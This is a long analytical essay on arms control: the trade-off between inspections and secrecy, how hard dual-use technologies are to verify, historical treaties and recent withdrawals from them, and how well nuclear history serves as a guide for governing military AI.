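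In the example, inspections might raise what A could get from a war above 7. If λ is 0.1, no deal can survive once that figure passes about 7.6, because there is not enough to give A what it could win by attacking and B what it could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming. If λ is 0.2, the limit is about 7.1. A weapon that B can build faster therefore needs more intrusive inspections but leaves less room for what those inspections reveal.

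The severity of the trade-off depends a good deal on where a state keeps its other secrets. Plants that make nuclear material are large, slow and few. Turning the material into a bomb is small-scale work that could go on at many military bases, and it can look like ordinary explosives testing. To rule it out, inspectors would need access to bases all over the country. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for a future American attack and that Iran would probably have refused to admit them.

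### Armies and air forces between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three cases: great-power rivalry between the world wars, the Cold War, and the long dispute over Iraq's weapons. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure the savings that easier verification would have brought.

Limits on warships needed no inspectors because rivals could watch each other's shipyards. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces in the 1920s and early 1930s but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers.

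Inspectors might have solved this problem. After 1919 Allied inspectors supervised German disarmament, and British and French officials thought the system worked, although it did not stop all cheating. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) cites the historian Richard Shuster on a German firm that made artillery under the guise of railway equipment. Germany had to accept the inspectors because it had lost the war, but when France insisted on inspections as part of a general agreement, Britain refused.

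British records explain why. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspectors reported how little Britain had. This fits the model only loosely, because in the model inspections help a rival to attack, whereas the British worried mainly about losing France's confidence. American officials had the more straightforward fear that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

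### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. The United States concluded that the programmes were continuing and invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes from them also handled his personal security, so anyone who questioned its staff might learn how to reach him. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites of this kind. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger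 the regime.

Saddam had good reason to worry. The United States was helping his opponents at home. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In theory, a neutral inspector can avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying, but Iraq shows how hard it is to convince a state that an inspector is neutral.

American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

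Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. Debs and Monteiro had doubted that inspectors could ever prove that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the American-led Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost. But this group worked in a country that American troops already occupied. A US government that wanted to overthrow Saddam might also have broken a deal with him even if it had been certain that he had disarmed.

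### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

The trade-off was easier to manage in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet SS-20 missiles could hit targets across Europe, and American Pershing II missiles could hit Moscow within minutes. Both travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so neither side could count them reliably by satellite.

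In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit factories that made stealth aircraft or radars. Coe and Vaynman report that critics called the American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see the factory where Kellogg's made the cereal. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

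During the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers found a way to inspect Soviet missiles that revealed less about them. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. Inspectors at the factory gate could use a kind of X-ray scanner to measure each missile's second stage through its closed canister. They could identify the missile this way but learn very little else. Soviet officials watched the scanner closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

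The Soviet government had also changed its mind about inspectors. At a meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that Americans who inspected Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the forces' weakness and disorganisation. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals more than endanger the country. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering, perhaps partly as a bluff, to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the Americans had asked only to post them at the gates.

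The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated the missiles it covered on both sides. It allowed inspections on short notice, but only at agreed places, and the inspections ended after a set period. Each government understood that the other could still hide some violations.

### The missile freeze and SALT I

Coe and Vaynman's other Cold War comparison is less convincing. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at current numbers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. But they believed that nobody could verify a freeze without inspectors, which left no acceptable version of the deal.

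SALT I had no inspectors, and it limited launchers rather than missiles. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made the agreement possible.

Vaynman and Volpe explain the same events differently, although Jane Vaynman is an author of both studies. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for spacecraft and weapons, so an inspector would have had to visit the space programme as well. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart and attributed this to changes in the rockets.

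Both changes probably helped, but neither proves that problems with verification had stopped the freeze. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union permanently behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. By the time the SALT talks opened, the Soviets had caught up in land-based missiles, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better verification from that of parity.

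### Which technologies are hardest to verify

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so calling one "dual use" explains little about whether states can limit it. Vaynman and Volpe replace the label with two separate measures.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert one version into the other. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, for example, because it has armour and large guns. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, rivals need to look more closely.

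**Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Inspecting a highly integrated technology also reveals information about many other things, so the inspected state has more to lose.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since about 1760. Some of the technologies changed over time, so the study compares 29 episodes.

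| Easy to tell military from civilian? | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with few problems of verification |
| No | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Intrusive inspections, or rules that cover only part of the technology |
| Yes | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements without inspectors, or with inspectors only in set places |
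| No | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why a narrow range of uses helps verification. Only inspectors can tell whether a plant is making fuel or bomb material, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They raised no concern about wider military dangers, and they saw a benefit in proving to Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

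With conventional weapons, the inspected state has more to hide, but its rivals need to see less to verify compliance. The Korean War armistice limited inspectors to certain ports of entry, and the Egypt–Israel peace treaty limited them to certain zones.

The scheme has weaknesses. Two of its four groups are very small, and the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. The list also mixes voluntary agreements with terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. One of the five hardest cases, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They count it as support for their argument because nobody could verify compliance. That seems fair, since the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining.

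### Anti-satellite weapons

Satellites and other spacecraft are the most useful test, because they moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In 1966 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would find it "extremely difficult to conceal" a programme to put bombs in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty could do without inspectors. During the 1970s both countries built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with other objects, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites, so inspections would have revealed much more sensitive information.

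The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans answered that it was a civilian craft but could not work out how to prove it would never attack a satellite. They in turn suspected that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on its satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American spacecraft.

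Vaynman and Volpe reject some historians' view that the end of détente was to blame instead, arguing that the talks had stalled well before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In June of that year, the two governments had signed a second SALT treaty on missiles while making almost no progress on satellites. This is good evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument about the first round of talks, but weaker evidence about the later ones. Reagan wanted missile defences that might have operated in space, so his government had reasons to oppose a ban even if it could have verified one.

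### Drones and AI

Drones joined the hardest group later. Armed forces already used them widely before 2006, but drones were expensive and had almost no civilian uses, so they were easy to recognise as military. In 1987 several governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and each relied on its own intelligence to check whether the others complied. American regulators issued the first licence for a commercial drone in 2006. Civilian manufacturers then made drones smaller and cheaper, and military and civilian models began to look alike. With a few changes, a drone that delivers relief supplies can deliver a bomb. By 2012 the export limits covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, and governments had agreed on no new limits by 2020, when Vaynman and Volpe's data end.

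They expect AI to be at least as hard to control, and they call the obstacles "insurmountable". A rival would have to inspect a system's source code to learn what the system is for, but showing the code might reveal how to defeat other weapons that used the same software.

That forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as guidance systems, mainly because arms control deals with the weapons themselves. Including them would also have made the theory look better than it deserved. Kinetic military AI is mostly a technology that improves other weapons, and those weapons differ greatly in how easy they are to see. A small attack drone can pass for a toy, but the 40-metre uncrewed submarines that China is testing need docks and maintenance crews. Limiting the number of these submarines would raise much the same problems as limiting ordinary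 submarines, which Vaynman and Volpe place among the technologies states have managed to restrict. A rule about what the submarines' software may decide would be far harder to check.

For technologies in the hardest group, they suggest rules about behaviour instead of limits on what a state may own. Rivals can observe what a weapon does without inspecting the factory, though they can respond only after the damage is done. This approach works well for poison gas, because victims can tell it was used, but less well for autonomy, because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could find out only because the attackers had left the computer unencrypted.

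### Political upheaval and the timing of agreements

A technology's features change slowly, so they do not explain why states reach an agreement in one year and not another. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) looks to domestic politics for the answer. She collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and finds that upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or mass protests, makes agreements with it more likely. This holds even when nobody abroad knows whether the new leader will be better or worse than the old one.

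In Vaynman's explanation, a government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If upheaval brings that figure closer to 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections in case the rival does cheat. Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", upheaval makes two governments that have relied on an informal understanding less sure of each other, so they write the understanding down and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

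Vaynman's main example of risking is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him in Miami and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty that December. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, a 1999 Indian-Pakistani declaration on confidence-building measures, and the 2015 agreement with Iran.

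The effect of uncertainty about a new leader is hard to separate from the effect of the leader himself. The Soviet Union's leadership changes in 1982 and 1984 produced no treaty on these missiles. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 did produce one, which suggests that his views mattered more than American doubts about them.

Even so, preparation seems to have helped. In late 1983, just after the first round of talks broke down and more than a year before Gorbachev took power, the Pentagon asked a government laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. When Gorbachev became willing to accept inspectors, the Americans already had people working on a form of inspection both sides could tolerate.

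### What verification does not explain

Dodge (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that hostility blocks arms control, and that agreements follow once relations have improved and states want fewer weapons anyway. The strategist Colin Gray used to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" SALT I is a strong counterexample, since the United States was mining the harbours of a Soviet ally when Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. But Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties supports Gray. Japan left because it no longer accepted the ratio, although battleships were as easy to count in 1934 as in 1922.

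States can also use verification as an excuse to avoid an agreement. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. Anyone relying only on the public record of such talks will therefore overestimate how often verification was the real obstacle.

The failure to ban multiple warheads in 1970 is the hardest case for Coe and Vaynman, because a ban on test flights would have needed no inspectors. They could answer that the temptation to cheat (G in their formula) was unusually large, but nobody can measure G before a negotiation, and a researcher who knows the talks failed can always conclude that it was high. A simpler explanation is that neither government wanted a ban very much.

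## Which agreements lasted and which broke down

Verification is only one of several conditions that affect whether an arms control agreement lasts. The naval treaties lasted only 14 years, even though rivals could easily count each other's battleships. The Geneva Gas Protocol had no inspectors, but the major powers still did not use gas on each other in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth give a fuller list of conditions in their survey of arms control, which has a summary table of 44 entries, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

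The survey counts an agreement as a success if it restrains how states develop, build, deploy or use a weapon. Success can be temporary. It can also be partial, so Syria's gas attacks do not make the Chemical Weapons Convention a failure. This standard measures how states behave, but not whether the agreement caused the behaviour. For example, the survey lists the 1967 ban on weapons on the Moon as a success, although probably no government had much use for weapons there.

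### What makes restraint desirable and feasible

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and its perceived horror, which covers cruel wounds, harm to civilians, and the danger that the weapon will upset the political order or make a crisis harder to control.

A weapon's military value affects whether states give it up more than the suffering it causes. Nuclear weapons cause far worse suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are so useful. Most armies have given up gas, even though it has some value in forcing an enemy to fight in masks.

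States may not need to negotiate limits on a weapon that has little military value. In the First World War, some German soldiers carried a bayonet with a saw edge, which was meant for cutting wood but reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew the bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they found with one.

Feasibility depends on four things:

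- **Clarity.** Each side has to know what the rule forbids. "No gas" is clear, but "no AI" would not be.
- **Ability to comply.** Soldiers have to be able to obey the rule and still fight. Submarine crews could not.
- **Verification.** Each side needs some way of seeing whether the other is complying, though it may not need inspectors.
- **Number of states.** An agreement is easier when only a few countries can build the weapon.

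Scharre and Lamberth built on two earlier lists. Sean Watts gives six criteria that affect how easily a weapon can be regulated: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds it causes with their usual methods, how much it disrupts the existing order, and how notorious it has become. Crootof gives eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. Four concern the weapon: whether it causes needless injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, whether it has proved useful, and whether anything else could do its job. The other four concern the ban: whether it is narrow and clear, whether it builds on an existing rule, whether the public supports it, and how many countries join and which ones.

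All three schemes treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor, but they disagree more about what else to include. Watts concentrates on the weapon, while Crootof also considers how governments write the ban. Scharre and Lamberth add verification and the ability to comply, neither of which appears in their summaries of the other two lists. Including the ability to comply helps explain a kind of failure that the older lists explain badly, such as that of the 1936 submarine rules, which Germany at first ordered its crews to obey.

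### Complete bans, conditional rules and numerical limits

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have generally outlasted rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances but not others. Of the three entries their table classes as regulating use, the rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on landmines failed, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results. The table classes the 1907 rule on bombing as a ban, but it was also conditional, protecting only undefended towns, and it failed too.

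A conditional rule is fragile in war because each attack raises a question of fact, such as whether the targeted ship resisted, and the victim may retaliate against what it sees as a violation.

But the wording of a rule may reflect what governments already intend to do, as well as affect whether they comply. Governments tend to write conditional rules for weapons they want to keep, and they are likely to use those weapons in a war. In the case of submarines, they might have broken a complete ban just as quickly.

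The best evidence comes from gas and mines, because governments tried both partial restrictions and complete bans on each. The 1899 declaration on gas covered only some projectiles and failed, while the 1925 ban on all use mostly held. The 1980 rules on mines failed, while the 1997 ban has largely succeeded among its members. Both comparisons favour complete bans, although those bans also had other advantages. Armies had learned between 1915 and 1925 that gas did not win wars, and the 1997 ban was easier to keep because the countries most attached to mines did not join it.

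Complicated limits have worked under different conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to long, technical rules on missiles and missile defences, and most of these agreements held for years. Scharre and Lamberth point out that only two governments had to agree, and that the rules governed what each side built and deployed in peacetime, so nobody had to interpret them during combat.

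The survey also supports its claim that legal status matters little. Six of its entries involve no binding treaty. Three are cases of tacit restraint: saw-edged bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. The others are informal arrangements to limit exports, such as the Australia Group, whose members have cooperated since 1985 to prevent the spread of the means of making chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth rate all six as at least partly successful, while several binding treaties failed outright. However, this comparison probably overstates the success of informal restraint, because historians can find the text of a broken treaty and evidence of its violation but may find no trace of an unspoken understanding that collapsed after a few months.

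### When each rule came

The table compares the main weapons in the record. A rule "held" if it restrained most of the states it bound for at least a decade.

| Weapon | First major use | First rule | First rule that held | Form of the rule that held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1899 | 1925, mostly between states able to retaliate | Ban on all use |
| Bombing towns from the air | 1914 | 1899 | None | None |
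| Submarines against merchant ships | 1915 | 1907, for all warships | None | None |
| Dreadnought battleships | 1914 | 1922 | 1922, until 1936 | Limits on tonnage and size for five powers |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963, on tests | 1963 | Ban on all but underground tests |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | None | 1963 | 1963 | Ban on placing them there |
| Nationwide missile defences | None before the rule | 1972 | 1972, until 2002 | Equal limits on sites for two powers |
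| Anti-personnel mines | Second World War | 1980 | 1997, among members | Complete ban |
| Blinding lasers | None | 1995 | 1995 | Ban on use and transfer |
| Cluster munitions | Vietnam War | 2008 | 2008, among members | Ban with technical exemptions |

The timing of a rule alone explains little about whether it lasted. Six of the first rules came before the weapon's first major use, and three of them held. Of the four that came afterwards, three held. Early rules survived when governments saw little use for the weapon, as with bombs in orbit, or when two equal rivals gave it up together, as with missile defences.

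The last column of the table shows that governments accepted limits on numbers or testing for weapons they valued highly, such as battleships and nuclear weapons, and bans on use for weapons they could do without. No rule in the table stopped a country in a major war from using a weapon it expected would win the war.

### How the limits on great-power forces ended

The rules on bombing and submarines broke down in combat. The limits on missiles and armies ended when governments withdrew from them or let them expire, either in peacetime or away from the fighting.

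The **ABM Treaty** lasted 30 years, until the United States left in June 2002 after giving six months' notice. President George W. Bush wanted a defence against a small number of missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran, but the treaty banned nationwide systems.

The United States withdrew from the **INF Treaty** in August 2019. It had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. China, which had never belonged to the treaty, had meanwhile built a large force of missiles in the ranges the treaty covered. American officials complained about both the alleged Russian violation and China's missiles.

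**The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty.** This 1990 treaty limited how many tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have. The Warsaw Pact dissolved a year later, and most of its members eventually joined NATO. A new version negotiated in 1999 would have replaced the alliance limits with national ones, but NATO countries refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO's members then suspended their own participation.

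Scharre and Lamberth say that all three treaties "collapsed in [a] multipolar world". That description fits the INF Treaty well, because a third power was building the weapons the other two had given up, and it fits the ABM Treaty fairly well. It fits the treaty on armies in Europe badly, because the problem with that treaty was that members of one alliance had moved to the other, which made the old balance meaningless.

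New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported "handshake deal" between the two governments to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor.

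Those six months produced no agreement. In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better deal that included China. A source told the paper that no talks were under way and that Russia saw no point in further proposals.

Adding China makes it much harder to define equal limits. Suppose Russia insists on as many warheads as the United States, while the United States insists on as many as Russia and China combined, because it might have to deter both at once. No limits can satisfy both demands unless China has no warheads. Either the United States or Russia would have to accept less than what it considers parity, or the three countries would have to limit something other than total warheads.

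The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

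### Withdrawals from the mine and cluster munitions bans

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before the recent withdrawals. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. According to MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Each country had to wait only six months after giving notice, and all five cited the threat from Russia.

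The treaty does not let a country at war withdraw, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that December that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Their objection seems to have had little practical effect. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, found that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines. The other governments it found using them were Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, none of which is a member.

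Of the six NATO members that border Russia, all but Norway have left the mine ban treaty, so it has lost much of its membership in the part of Europe where armies have the strongest reason to want mines. It still binds 162 countries, only slightly fewer than before, since Lebanon joined as those countries were leaving.

The mine ban treaty is also losing influence over the United States, which never joined but had long limited its own use of mines. Abramson reports that in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled a 2022 policy restricting their use. American commanders may now use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty bans, anywhere in the world.

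Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and was the first from that treaty, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 112 full members and another 12 countries that have signed but not ratified. Full membership is one higher than a year earlier because Vanuatu joined.

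No full member of the treaty is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. The weapon remains common outside the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used it between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and Human Rights Watch reports evidence of production in nine countries. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals the campaign has recorded.

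The members' perfect record overstates how much the treaty restrains countries, because a country that expects to need cluster munitions can stay out, as Finland and Poland did, or withdraw so that it can use them, as Lithuania did. Still, withdrawing requires a government to defend its decision in public and wait six months, which may be enough to deter one that only slightly wants the weapon.

### Gray's objection

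These withdrawals fit Colin Gray's argument in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that states that need arms control are too hostile to agree on anything that matters, and that states friendly enough to agree have little to fear from each other's weapons.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) develops this argument with a century of American examples. Dodge argues that negotiations alone do not improve relations, that rivals build what their own goals require whatever the United States does, and that they ignore treaties that become inconvenient. She recommends that Washington appoint a "Red Team" to look for wishful thinking in its own position, but does not want it to stop negotiating.

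Missile defence is one of her better examples. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to stop expanding its offensive forces if the United States gave up its defences. The Soviet Union added many more warheads anyway. Supporters of the ABM Treaty also expected Russia to build more missiles if the United States left, but within months of the United States announcing its withdrawal, the two countries signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads.

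The example is stronger evidence against those predictions than against the treaty. SALT I had not limited the number of warheads, and the United States added many in the 1970s too. Russia in 2002 was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, so it had reasons to reduce its forces whatever happened to missile defences.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin answered the general objection three decades before Gray's book. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they describe arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Two governments can each want to defeat the other while both want to avoid an accidental war or ruinous military spending.

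The Second World War supports their view, since Britain and Germany were bitter enemies and neither used gas on the other. Gray might reply, largely correctly, that gas had little military value. But then the failure of restraint would depend on the weapon's value as well as on hostility.

Agreements made when relations are good can also have effects after relations worsen. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make anti-personnel mines again. The ban had required them to destroy their stockpiles, so it will limit how many mines their armies can lay until the new factories deliver. This shortage shows that the agreement restrained them, though Gray's followers would take it as a reason never to have joined.

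Gray was right that hostility between states works against arms control. Rising hostility has contributed to the end of most of the agreements that collapsed since 2007, and the mine ban lost members where the threat grew most. But his claim is too strong as a law. It is also hard to disprove, because a critic can always say afterward that a successful agreement wasn't needed. A fairer test would be to rate how hostile the parties were, and how much they wanted the weapon, before the talks began.

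### How much a few linked cases can prove

Scharre and Lamberth's 44 entries provide far fewer than 44 independent tests. Twenty date from the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union shaped many of those. Some later successes also grew out of earlier ones. The bans on chemical and biological weapons built on an ancient aversion to poison, and the campaign against cluster munitions copied the one against mines.

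Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge this dependence on history, which produces some odd rules. For example, police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it on an enemy. A government trying to ban a new weapon with no such history might be less likely to succeed than the survey's list of successes suggests.

The scheme also has many factors for so few cases. The six factors are military value, horror, clarity, ability to comply, verification and the number of states. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations, more than the number of entries in the survey. Several explanations can therefore fit the record equally well, and Scharre and Lamberth do not assign weights to the factors that would let anyone test one explanation against another.

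They also judged each weapon's value after its agreement had succeeded or failed. In April 1915, gas opened a gap in the line near Ypres that months of shelling had not, though it looks like a poor weapon today. The survey leaves out weapons that governments never seriously tried to limit, such as the machine gun, so it cannot show how often restraint is possible.

Judgments about whether an agreement has succeeded can also change quickly. In 2022 the survey rated both the American–Russian limits on nuclear launchers and the mine ban as successes, but within four years the limits had expired and five members had left the ban. A similar survey in 1913 would have found that nobody had yet broken the 1899 gas declaration in a war.

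## Whether nuclear weapons are a good comparison for military AI

Many writers on AI look to nuclear history for lessons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so, many of them about advanced AI in general rather than weapons. Applied to kinetic military AI, the argument has three premises:

- Military AI threatens rival states on something like the scale of nuclear weapons.
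- The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons although they were enemies.
- The conditions that made those limits possible also hold for military AI.

If all three premises are true, today's rivals could probably limit military AI in similar ways. The premise about the superpowers is sound, although they also failed to agree on the Baruch Plan and on multiple warheads. The other two premises are much weaker.

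Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists five parallels between AI and nuclear weapons. Both need rare expertise, are led by a few states, raise ethical and legal doubts, could transform strategy quickly, and could end in catastrophe. But he adds that armies can use AI at every level of force, from a skirmish to a nuclear war, which weakens the comparison considerably. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into agreeing to a hotline and a test ban within a year. Armies already use AI in strikes too small to make any government fear for its survival. The parallel about a few leading states also fits weapons less well now, since Ukraine had no great technological lead and yet guides drones with AI.

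Military AI poses a danger most like that of nuclear weapons where it might reveal the location of missile submarines or help decide whether to launch. In those cases, arms control would largely have to cover the nuclear forces themselves.

### Maas's three lessons

In 2019, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history: norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organised groups of experts can start arms control, and complex military systems have accidents that human control will not prevent.

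Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states was based on a secret study that Robert McNamara had given him a month earlier. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He also thought the cost might later fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Four of the eight built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

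It is hard to say how much norms explain why these countries did not build nuclear weapons. Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies, and a promise of American protection gave them less reason to build a bomb. Neutral Sweden is better evidence for a norm, although cost and opposition at home mattered there too. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries could make.

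These obstacles would do little to slow the spread of AI-guided drones. An ally's promise to retaliate is no substitute for a brigade's own drones, and anyone can buy the parts. Maas's first lesson therefore gives more hope for norms about how armies use such weapons than for norms about who may own them.

Maas uses the term "epistemic communities" for networks of specialists who share knowledge and ways of judging evidence. The usual nuclear example is the Pugwash conferences, whose influence on the Soviet view of missile defence remains uncertain. Earlier, before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep research on fission secret. Hatz reports that the researcher Katja Grace found his success limited or ambiguous at best.

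Experts did better when they offered governments something that both sides wanted. American engineers developed permissive action links, electronic locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. Each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. A similar lock for autonomous weapons is attractive but would probably sit close to the targeting software, which armies least want to show a rival. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, found that sharing the more complex technologies took a lot of trust for this reason.

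Maas borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accidents" for failures that arise when the closely linked parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. Maas concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate for many military uses of AI.

The best-known nuclear near-accident supports only half of this. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz use the case to argue for human control, since a person caught the machine's error.

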